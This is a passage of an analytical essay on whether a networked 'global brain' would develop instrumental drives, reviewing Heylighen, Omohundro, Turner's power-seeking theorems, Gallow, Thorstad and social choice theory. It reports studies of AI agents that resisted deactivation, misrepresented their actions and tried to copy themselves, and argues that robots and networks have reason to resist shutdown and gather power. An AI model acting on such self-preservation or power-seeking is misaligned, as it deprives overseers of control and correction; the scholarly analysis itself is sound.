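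They also had to compete for resources, so they evolved a drive to get as much as they could and to keep rivals from getting it. Heylighen traces animal pecking orders, the human appetite for wealth and status, and the history of coups and wars to this competition.

AI has no such history. Heylighen calls it "allotelic", from the Greek for "other" and "goal", because its goals come from its users. A data centre needs electricity and cooling, but its staff provide them, and a program whose power failed would stop. Developers and customers select AI systems for usefulness. If anything, Heylighen expects this selection to make them servile, and he worries about chatbots that encourage users in their delusions.

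He makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. If such agents varied and competed, selection might favour the ones that spread fastest, whether or not they were useful. They could then evolve values of their own and compete with people for electricity.

This plausibly explains why a language model wouldn't spontaneously want to rule the world, but Omohundro and Bostrom don't claim that it would. Their argument is about what an agent has reason to do once it has a goal, wherever that goal came from. The chess robot got its goal from its owner, and it has reason to resist being unplugged even though it has no metabolism or evolutionary history.

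Heylighen accepts that explaining where drives come from doesn't solve the separate problem of instrumental goals. He answers that problem by arguing that intelligent systems have many values that restrain one another, and by appealing to the frame problem.

### Many values that check one another

An animal that ate every berry it found would eventually die of poisoning. The psychologist Donald Campbell described how evolution prevents this with vicarious selectors, inner mechanisms that stop a harmful action before natural selection eliminates the animal. A bitter taste makes the animal spit the berry out. Pain makes it pull back from a thorn, and it later avoids thorn bushes on sight. Hormones, the immune system, fear and social norms serve a similar function.

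Heylighen stresses that an organism never adds these up into one number. Each selector responds to its own part of the situation. Someone who is very hungry eats without restraint, but remembers their diet when less hungry. When a hunter creeping towards an animal hears a twig crack, fear takes over from appetite. Heylighen calls this inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature", since an extreme course of action that suits one selector will usually conflict with another.

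The same is harder to say of a global brain, even though its members want different things. Heylighen describes the selectors in a human brain as stakeholders who hold a discussion, but a selector in a body can block an action entirely, as when a bitter taste stops an animal from swallowing. A member who refuses a request in challenge propagation closes only one route, so when the first parts dealer couldn't help the clinic, the request went to the second.

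Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten members would independently refuse a harmful request 80 per cent of the time.

| How the request travels | Calculation | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All ten members have to agree | 0.2¹⁰ | about 1 in 10 million |
| Any one of the ten is enough | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ | about 89 per cent |
| All ten rely on one AI model, which decides for them | 0.2 | 20 per cent |

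The members are equally scrupulous in the first two cases, but their differences make the network extremely cautious in the first and almost guarantee that somebody will say yes in the second. A diverse network therefore has strong checks only where its rules require many members to agree.

Of Heylighen's other premises, the idea that goals come from users applies easily to the network, and it resembles his earlier view that the global brain would take its goals from humanity. His claim about autopoiesis is harder to apply. If drives belong to systems that maintain themselves, and society is a superorganism of that kind, as global brain researchers describe it, then a global brain could have drives.

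### The frame problem

Heylighen's other answer to instrumental convergence is about computation. He uses "the frame problem" to mean that an agent can't examine every possible consequence of its actions, so it needs some way to tell what is relevant.

He starts with chess, where a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. In the real world, there is no limit to what could happen next.

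An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible might decide to remove every obstacle first. Heylighen's list of possible obstacles includes every human being, as well as hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, sunspots and nesting birds. The AI would need a strategy for each, and the strategies interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but lead to more rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would introduce concrete rot.

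No computer could work through all this, even one that used every particle in the universe. Heylighen concludes that an AI trying to maximise utility is "astronomically unlikely" to achieve the instrumental goals that would enable it to exterminate humanity. If he is right, the same would apply to a global brain, since a network of all the world's computers would still be far too small.

He also thinks maximisation is the wrong way to understand achieving a goal. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby described achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. A person buying a chair, for instance, wants it to be comfortable, safe, affordable and not too ugly, and has no formula for trading one of these against another.

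### Planning without searching everything

Heylighen's figures are correct, but they count sequences that no sensible planner would examine. A chess program that looks four moves ahead at each turn has 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences to consider, or about 49 million in a game of 60 turns, which a modern computer can easily handle. Chess programs beat every human player without examining anything close to 10⁸⁸ sequences, and Heylighen himself says that extra computing power greatly improves their play.

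His second example supports his argument even less. A language model writes one word at a time. If it scores all 10,000 words at each of 500 steps, it makes 5 million comparisons and usually produces a reasonable answer. Nobody needs it to find the best of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, which would be impossible.

The same is true of instrumental goals. The chess robot can discover that it should resist its owner by comparing a future in which it is switched off with one in which it isn't. A paperclip factory doesn't have to remove every obstacle either. If power cuts cause 60 per cent of its stoppages and rust causes 25 per cent, an AI can prevent 85 per cent of them by dealing with those two causes, without removing minor obstacles such as nesting birds.

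A resource such as money can be useful before its owner knows what it will be needed for. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, each costing £100. Exactly one will fail next month, and all are equally likely to. If the manager buys a spare part now, there is a one in a hundred chance that it will be the right one. If the manager keeps the £100 instead, it can buy whichever part fails, provided the shop has it in stock.

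A manager who keeps money in reserve does better than one who stocks particular spare parts, and doesn't have to predict anything. The harder the future is to predict, the greater the advantage of money over any particular part. So an agent that can't examine all the consequences of its actions has more reason to gather general-purpose resources than one that can. A limited planner would rely on simple rules like "get more money", much as chess players try not to lose pieces even when they can't see what they will need them for.

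No animal calculates a utility function, but by Heylighen's own account animals still have drives for survival and resources. These drives come from local rules that he calls vicarious selectors. A system can therefore have drives even if nobody can compute a realistic utility function.

### A reply from Heylighen's account of relevance

Heylighen's discussion of rules of thumb in the paper allows a reply. He says most of them work only for one kind of problem. Knowing how to win at chess, for example, doesn't help anyone choose a school. The only one he considers generally useful is hill-climbing, in which an agent keeps taking whichever next step looks best and backtracks when it reaches a dead end.

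To judge what looks best, an agent needs a sense of what is good in its present situation. Heylighen thinks this sense comes from the many values the agent has learned through experience, and that a single final goal can't provide it. Every step towards the goal must also look sensible by those values. The agent would therefore gather resources where experience suggests this is appropriate, and its other values would stop it from going too far.

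Heylighen gives the example of a language model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production. He expects its answer to cover wire, machinery and perhaps new materials. Even if flesh could be turned into paperclips, he sees zero probability that the design would involve using people, because he believes the model has absorbed human values from its training texts. By the same reasoning, the clinic with the broken refrigerator might keep a spare compressor, but it wouldn't try to buy every compressor in the world.

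This is a reasonable reply to the fear of an agent that gathers resources without limit, but making it means giving up the claim that computation rules out instrumental drives. People's safety then depends on the values the agent has learned, which could be better or worse. An agent that learned from human experience would have come across much advice to save money, make allies and keep its options open. It would also know how often people have gone further, since humans, as Heylighen himself says, compete for wealth, power and status by instinct.

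In a global brain, this filtering would have to come from the members' preferences and the weights of the links between them. If compressors run short, dealers who stockpiled them can supply clinics faster than the rest. The clinics benefit, so the links to those dealers gain weight and bring them more business. Other dealers notice and start stockpiling too. The members have then trained the network to reward accumulation without any of them needing to look more than one step ahead.

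## Whether power-seeking requires a single fixed goal

Defenders of the instrumental drives can accept most of Goertzel's doubts about utility functions, because they think the drives come from pursuing goals competently, with or without a utility function. Omohundro's chess robot would have the same reason to resist its owner even if it never assigned numerical values to outcomes, as long as it was good at winning games and understood that unplugging it would shut it down. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI that spans many systems, likewise describes the drives as by-products of capable goal-seeking.

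Language models provide some evidence that power-seeking doesn't require a single fixed goal. Nobody writes a utility function into them, but *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes AI agents that resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. These agents were in experiments by the AI company Anthropic and the research groups Palisade Research and Apollo Research. Chin attributes the behaviour to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, without assuming a survival instinct. The experimenters put the agents in adversarial situations, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

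*Justice After Identity* (2026) warns against confusing three things that people call self-preservation. A model may write as though it wants to survive, it may keep itself running because that helps with an assigned task, or it may experience its own existence as valuable. A global brain could keep itself running for the sake of a task without feelings or a utility function. But it would need a task, and its tasks are many and constantly changing.

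### Omohundro on the "global mind"

Goertzel interviewed Omohundro about the dangers of new technology in *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI* (April 2011). Omohundro said he was coming to see humanity and its culture as a kind of "global mind", because many of a person's values make sense only as part of that larger whole. He suggested building AI to "integrate, preserve, and extend" this mind instead of imitating individual people. He didn't discuss whether the global mind would try to preserve itself.

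He also preferred an "ecosystem" of many different AI systems to a single dominant one, whose design mistakes might quickly become irreversible. A society could limit how much matter and free energy each system uses and leave it free within those limits. He considered this plan vulnerable to "coalitions of small agents that act together to overthrow the overall structure". He thought the ecosystem would be much more stable if its designers built agents that wanted to cooperate.

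Nothing in the interview supports the claim that a global brain would lack drives. If anything, the worry about coalitions raised there counts against it. A hundred systems, each limited to 1 per cent of the world's computers, could control all of them by acting together, without any system exceeding its limit.

### Turner's theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that power helps with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, so an agent with a γ of 0 cares only about the next step.

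In a thought experiment, a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a cupboard that the robot can never leave. The right branch leads to a hall with doors to a kitchen, a workshop and a garden, and the robot can stay for good in whichever it chooses. Each place has a reward drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The robot knows the rewards, but an observer doesn't.

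If the robot is very patient, only where it ends up matters. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right. So going right is best three times in four, even though the observer knows nothing about the robot's goal.

An impatient robot also cares about the reward in the hall, which it has to pass through. Let c be the cupboard's reward, h the hall's and m the highest of the three rooms'. After multiplying both totals by (1 − γ), the robot compares c on the left with (1 − γ)h + γm on the right. The average value of h is 1/2, and the average value of the highest of three random numbers is 3/4. Since c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is lower than some number in that range is the number itself. This gives

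chance that going right is best = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

| Patience of the robot | γ | Chance that going right is best |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the next step | 0 | 50 per cent |
| Fairly impatient | 0.5 | 62.5 per cent |
| Patient | 0.9 | 72.5 per cent |
| Cares only about where it ends up | 1 | 75 per cent |

In a similar example, Turner and colleagues also observe that an agent with a γ of 0 does not tend to prefer the branch with more options, because it never looks far enough ahead to use them.

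They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of (best achievable total − the state's own reward)

By this definition the hall has a power of 3/4 and the cupboard 1/2, whatever the robot's patience.

The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders, each giving a different reward function. The highest number falls on the cupboard in 6 of them and on a room to the right in 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of end states contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one. Shutdown usually leads to no other state, so they conclude that most reward functions favour avoiding it.

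They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They accept that nobody yet understands formally when one agent's pursuit of power takes power away from others.

The option with more power also isn't always the better one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action with more power is best only one time in three. These numbers fit a case where a long road leads to three towns and a shorter road leads to two of them. A traveller who knows their destination takes the long road only if they want the third town.

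The theorem covers many goals, but it assumes that each agent perfectly pursues a single reward function. It therefore lets us predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal, but it doesn't show that a system without a lasting goal would behave the same way.

### Systems that can change direction

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the requirement that the agent be optimal or even have a reward function. They assume only a rule that takes a setting as input and produces a decision. They call the rule retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

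The main example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. If he values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, he goes left. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes him go to the cherry instead, and swapping those of death and the apple makes him go to the apple. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two lead to death and four to fruit.

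The same counting works for a rule that doesn't involve wanting anything. If the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man goes left toward the ghost only when it is 1, he survives under five of the six settings. A rule that always sends him to the ghost is not retargetable, because he dies under every setting.

The general theorem applies when each setting that leads to outcome A can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to outcome B, and no two settings that lead to A share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A, and for the robot at the fork, n is 3.

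Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be easier to retarget, and so will have stronger power-seeking tendencies. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early algorithm called DQN couldn't get out of the first room, so no choice of reward could send it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can explore far more of the game, so its users can direct it toward many more outcomes.

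They also show that the kind of retargeting matters. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first actions and will die unless it first climbs down a ladder. If changing the setting only changes the player's first action, most settings make it take one of the other four, and it dies. If changing the setting changes which final outcome the player aims for, most settings make it climb down the ladder, because it has to survive to reach nearly all of those outcomes.

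### Whether the global brain is such a system

A network that takes on whatever challenge arrives seems extremely retargetable, and challenge propagation is meant to provide that flexibility. The same network could find a compressor for a clinic or a teacher for a school.

The model in Heylighen's papers selects which member to pass a challenge to next, but no part of it predicts where the network will end up. This is closer to choosing a first action than to aiming for a final outcome. If someone shuffled the weights of all the links, challenges would take different routes, but there is no reason to expect most of those routes to protect the network.

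Even a network that aimed for outcomes would have only a limited reason to protect itself if it handled each challenge separately. If a clinic asked it to repair a refrigerator, for example, it would need to keep running until the repair was done, but the request would give it no reason to keep running after that.

A network that prepares for later challenges is different. Suppose it has one workshop, and today someone needs a compressor. If it refits the workshop to make only compressors, it solves today's problem completely and scores 1. If it leaves the workshop as it is, its compressor is slightly worse and scores 0.9, but it can make pumps and fans equally well. Later requests are equally likely to be for any of the three.

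| What the network considers | Refit the workshop | Keep it general |
|---|---|---|
| Today's request only | 1 | 0.9 |
| Today's request and ten more | 1 + 10 × 1/3 ≈ 4.3 | 0.9 + 10 × 0.9 = 9.9 |

The network that considers each request in isolation refits the workshop and can then do nothing else. The network that prepares for later requests would keep its options open even if it expected at most one more and put the chance of that at only about 18 per cent.

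A network with many unknown goals therefore has more use for general-purpose power than one with a single known goal. The chess robot needs only the resources that help with chess. A network that will receive requests from billions of people is more like the manager who can't tell which part will fail and so keeps money in reserve. Turner and colleagues define power as an average over many goals, which describes almost exactly what such a network would need.

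The network could also have reason to take risks for that power. Suppose it is at the robot's fork and won't learn the rewards until after it has chosen. The hall is worth 3/4 on average and the cupboard 1/2. The network would choose the hall even if going there carried almost a one in three chance of ending up with nothing, since 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

The link-strengthening rule can't do this preparing, though, so another part of the network would have to. Reinforcement learning, which Heylighen includes in his plans for an offer network, does allow for future rewards, and its designers decide how much weight those rewards get. *Justice After Identity* anticipates a similar change in language models, whose apparent impartiality may depend on having no lasting stake in what they advise. Persistent memory and long-term objectives could give them such a stake, which could then influence their advice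 about oversight or their own replacement.

People will probably want the network to prepare for problems before they arise. If it looked for vaccine factories only after an epidemic had started, it would fall short of Heylighen's hope of tackling every challenge facing humanity. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are no cause for concern when an AI shares human interests, and most people would be glad if a hospital's network kept a generator in reserve. So whether a global brain has reason to gather power seems to depend less on whether it has a single goal than on how far ahead it plans.

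### Systems that give up their goals

In his review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel raises a different objection to Omohundro's list. He suspects that Omohundro and Bostrom have both projected the concerns of evolved animals onto machines, like a dog that assumes a future super-dog will mainly want meat, sex and a field to run in. He also complains that Bostrom's "wide range" of goals could mean 90 per cent of goals or 0.01 per cent.

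Goertzel then argues that competition could work against the drives instead of favouring them. Suppose two AI systems are each designing a successor. One will build only a successor that continues its own identity, while the other will build anything. The second has more designs to choose from, so its successor is more likely to win. A system that insisted on keeping one utility function through every redesign would be at a similar disadvantage. Goertzel therefore expects a struggle between superintelligences to favour those that care only about creating the most powerful successors.

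This is a good objection to the claim that AI would preserve itself and its goals, but not to the claim that it would seek power. The winners in Goertzel's scenario care only about power. He doesn't think a simple competition between powerful AI systems is very likely, but that is no reason to expect less power-seeking if one happens.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) also question whether a rational agent has to protect its goals. Suppose the chess robot does its best to win until it stops caring about chess. After that, it no longer wants to win, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. If rationality only means taking the right means to one's current goals, the robot was never irrational.

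An obvious reply is Omohundro's point that the robot has to decide whether to allow the change while it still cares about chess. This matters less for a global brain whose members keep bringing it new problems. Such a network could switch from one problem to the next without any loss of rationality, so it would not have to protect any one goal. It would still need resources, because a general workshop would be useful after each switch.

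### How strong the general thesis is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much we can predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires. Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflates. More resources may help Sia, but it doesn't follow that she will try to get them. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but most don't try to become one because the effort and the risk of failure are too great. What Sia would consider a sacrifice also depends on her desires, so we can't assume that her intelligence would let her get resources without sacrificing much.

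Gallow proves that in a single decision between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This agrees with the 50 per cent chance for the robot that cares only about the next step. With more options or a series of choices, he finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose options that allow her more choices later.

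A small example shows the bias towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them and be certain to choose a. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her a third. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler reject it.

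To illustrate the bias towards more choices, he imagines a series of prizes. Each day Sia can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and she is equally likely to prefer any of them, there is a four in five chance that she waits on the first day. The choice has the same structure as the robot's fork, with one option on one side and four on the other.

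Gallow then shows that wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at the start, and every other plan begins with pulling the trigger. So if Sia's desires are random and she settles on a complete plan in advance, she is much more likely to play.

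He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". He adds that a future without people might offer an agent fewer choices, since other agents keep giving it new decisions to make. That seems especially likely for a global brain, whose members supply its challenges and most of its abilities. A network that wanted to preserve its options might have a strong reason to keep its members, but not necessarily to let them leave.

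Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the counting itself. The paper replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a group of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, if the robot's cupboard contained ten shelves, each with its own independent reward, ten of the thirteen end states would be on the left, and going right would be best only 23 per cent of the time.

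A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one shelf and another. Thorstad agrees, but says this reply abandons the method of counting states, because the result now depends on what the agent cares about. He also doubts that rearranging an agent's values reveals much about how it will behave. Swapping the values he places on helping an old lady across the street and robbing her would make him a robber, but he was unlikely to grow up with those values.

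This is a serious problem for any forecast that treats goals as random. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge it, noting that designers try to specify good rewards. It is less of a problem for the workshop, because the network could use past requests to estimate which ones will come. Real requests may even increase the value of preparing, because people generally want food, electricity and medicine next year as well as today.

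In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. He defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers everything another does and something more. If the situation offers more in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

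Survival usually passes Tarsney's test. A dead agent can't influence anything, while a living one can usually get much the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and has other options too. Gallow's Russian roulette example doesn't contradict this. It shows that an agent may accept an added risk of death to get more choices, but not that death itself gives it any.

Tarsney admits that few real decisions are so simple. Most actions open some possibilities and close others, and an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals often can't say which action gives it more power. How much power an agent wants also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without wiping out its rivals, perhaps because it cares at least a little about their people.

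Tarsney expects the thesis to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. His proofs also assume that the agent maximises expected utility. A global brain that included everyone would have few rivals outside it, but it may not fit this assumption, because members who want different things may never act as one.

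## Whether agents with different aims can act as one

If a network's billions of members want different things, perhaps the network as a whole can't want anything. The Global Brain Institute could find good support for this in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose a small network consists of a hospital, a university and a power company. It can work on vaccines, schools or the electricity grid, and the table shows how much each member values each project.

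| Member | Vaccines | Schools | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| University | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Power company | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the members vote on two projects at a time, vaccines beat schools because the hospital and the power company prefer them. Schools beat the grid with the votes of the hospital and the university. But the grid beats vaccines with the votes of the university and the power company. Majority voting therefore produces no consistent ranking of the projects, even though each member has one.

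The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. No utility function fits these votes, so a network that followed its majority would be as easy to exploit as Omohundro's traveller, who keeps paying to go round the same three cities. Anyone who charged a small fee for a change of plan could move the network from schools to vaccines, then to the grid, then back to schools, and collect three fees.

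Cycles aren't inevitable. Each of the three members could rank the projects in six ways, which makes 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. Cycles also can't occur when the number of voters is odd and everyone judges the options on a single scale, such as cost, and prefers options closer to their own ideal.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. When two or more people rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings meets all five of these conditions:

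- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count, for example, breaks the fourth condition. It gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so every project in this network gets three points and the result is a tie instead of a cycle.

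Arrow's theorem applies to decision rules that use only how people rank the options. The economist Amartya Sen took it to show that good collective decisions need more information, such as how much each person would gain.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging result, using utility functions instead of rankings. He assumed that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

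U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

With equal weights, every project in the example scores 6, so the group has no preference among them. If the hospital's preferences count double, vaccines score 9, schools 8 and the grid 7, and the group has a clear aim. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be or who should set them.

Harsanyi also assumed, rather than proved, that the group would have a utility function. He worked out what a coherent group would want, but the network that votes by majority isn't coherent. Someone at the institute could therefore accept his whole proof and still deny that it applies to a global brain.

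The result still holds approximately when a group's utility function departs slightly from its members' unanimous preferences. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that such a function stays close to a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the weakened conditions allow a departure of 0.2, for instance, the function is never more than 0.1 from such a sum. But Nascimento also assumes that the group has a utility function.

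### Groups that need consistent judgments

Many organisations can't leave their decisions inconsistent, because they have to give reasons for them. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of three judges who have to grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
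|---|---|---|---|
| Did the first trial use inadmissible evidence? | Yes | No | No |
| Did someone force the appellant to confess? | No | Yes | No |
| Should the court grant a retrial? | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the retrial, they grant it by two to one. If they vote on the two reasons instead, they reject each by two to one, so they have no ground for a retrial. A court that wants its verdict to follow from its stated reasons may therefore have to refuse a retrial that most of its judges favour.

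Pettit and the political philosopher Christian List showed that this is a general problem. When questions are logically connected, no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can produce consistent collective judgments from every possible set of individual judgments. A group that insists on consistency has to give something up, often agreement with its majority on particular questions.

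When a decision depends on three reasons, a group can even do something that all its members oppose. Suppose a clinic, a parts dealer and an electrician are deciding whether their network should stockpile compressors. They agree to do so if a shortage is coming, a stockpile would help and the network can afford it.

| Member | Shortage coming? | Would it help? | Affordable? | Stockpile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
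| Clinic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dealer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Electrician | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A network that votes on the reasons for stockpiling resources, rather than on stockpiling itself, could start doing it even though no member wants it to or thinks it should.

The members might see this coming. The dealer, who thinks a stockpile wouldn't help, could vote insincerely that no shortage is coming, and the network would no longer have a majority for all three reasons. Some philosophers object to the idea of group agents because it hides the manoeuvres by which individuals control a group's decisions. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* concludes from an empirical test that the dilemma concerns the design of institutions and gives no reason to believe in group minds. That may be right, but the network's buying would still cause a shortage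 of compressors, whether or not the network has a mind.

*Collective Wisdom* suggests that an expert panel or a central bank's monetary policy committee might be an agent of sorts, because it has a procedure for forming joint judgments. A crowd of pedestrians in a town centre has no such procedure. Challenge propagation on its own looks more like the pedestrians, since members pass on work without voting on a joint judgment. An offer network with rules and a governing body would be closer to the committee.

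### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. This test does not depend on whether the group has a mind. It is close to what Goertzel's criticism of utility functions requires, because a utility function made up after the event would fail it.

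One of their examples is a common design in reinforcement learning. An "actor" program chooses actions that will get a high score from a "critic" program, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims for the reward itself, but under their assumptions the pair behaves as a single agent that maximises it. So a group can have a goal that none of its parts has.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much pollution, q, to allow. A citizen's utility was

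aq − bq² − dQ²

where Q is the world's total pollution and a, b and d differ from person to person. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. For comparison, they used a baseline that assumed nothing would change.

| Voting method | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
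|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves vote, citizens report how much each option is worth to them and pay for any loss their vote causes others. In a median vote, the middle preference wins. Under either method, treating a country of people who disagreed as a single agent predicted its behavior very well. When one randomly chosen citizen decided, treating the country as an agent predicted its behavior less well than assuming no change.

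Jørgensen and colleagues chose simple assumptions to illustrate the method, and giving countries the same kind of utility function as their citizens probably helped the predictions. But the result suggests that the decision procedure can matter more than whether the members agree. Challenge propagation lets whichever member receives a challenge decide what to do with it, so it is more like the random dictator than the median vote.

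They also prove that some groups can't be agents in more than a trivial sense. The proof covers groups whose members keep the same policies whatever else changes, provided the description of the group keeps all the information they act on. This offers little reassurance about a global brain, because its members are supposed to adapt.

### Committees with vetoes

Omohundro argued that an agent must act as if it had a utility function or risk losing resources for nothing. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth found an exception in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines a committee that changes its pizza only if both members agree. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

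Nobody can exploit this committee, because it never accepts a change that makes either member worse off. But it has no utility function, because it doesn't consistently prefer one of the two pizzas and isn't indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, it would swap them freely. Wentworth calls such preferences incomplete. He shows that a committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options.

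His main real-world example is a market. A market's behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on past trades, and the traders won't spontaneously redistribute it. Two markets with the same prices may therefore behave differently later. Since Heylighen uses the market as his model for the global brain, this is probably the best formal argument that a global brain could be efficient without a goal.

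Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee have reason to make a contract that gives it a single set of preferences. They imagine themselves choosing a pizza with these utilities:

| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

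John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so each could agree to give up his veto if the other does the same.

Suppose that a quarter of the time they will have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, and the rest of the time they will have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni. If both always gave up their vetoes, David would lose, because the change he dislikes comes up three times as often as the other. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random contract, in which David gives up his veto with a probability of one in three.

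| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both always give them up | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| David gives his up one time in three | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The random contract replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni without changing the amount of anchovy, so both members gain 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell argue that as long as such gaps remain, the members can gain by closing them, so the only stable result is a committee that acts like a single utility maximiser.

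They don't present this as a rigorous proof, and they list several weaknesses. Members may disagree about which offers are likely, or fail to agree on how to share the gains. The members in the example also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If the value of a pizza changes over time, they may need to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* sets out the original disagreement. One speaker expects competent traders not to pass up guaranteed gains. The other replies that most real systems meet only a weaker standard, that nobody can drain their money. Critics also argue that a single agent with incomplete preferences can avoid bad sequences of trades without completing its preferences. That argument is less useful for a global brain, because its members are real people and organisations that would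 gain by their own standards.

The difficulty of making contracts seems more important. Eight billion people form about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and most pairs will never negotiate anything. But an offer network is meant to find exchanges that benefit everyone involved. If software and AI agents made complicated bargains easy, the members would miss fewer of these exchanges. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the better an offer network works, the more it may come to behave like one agent.

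### Agreeing on capacity

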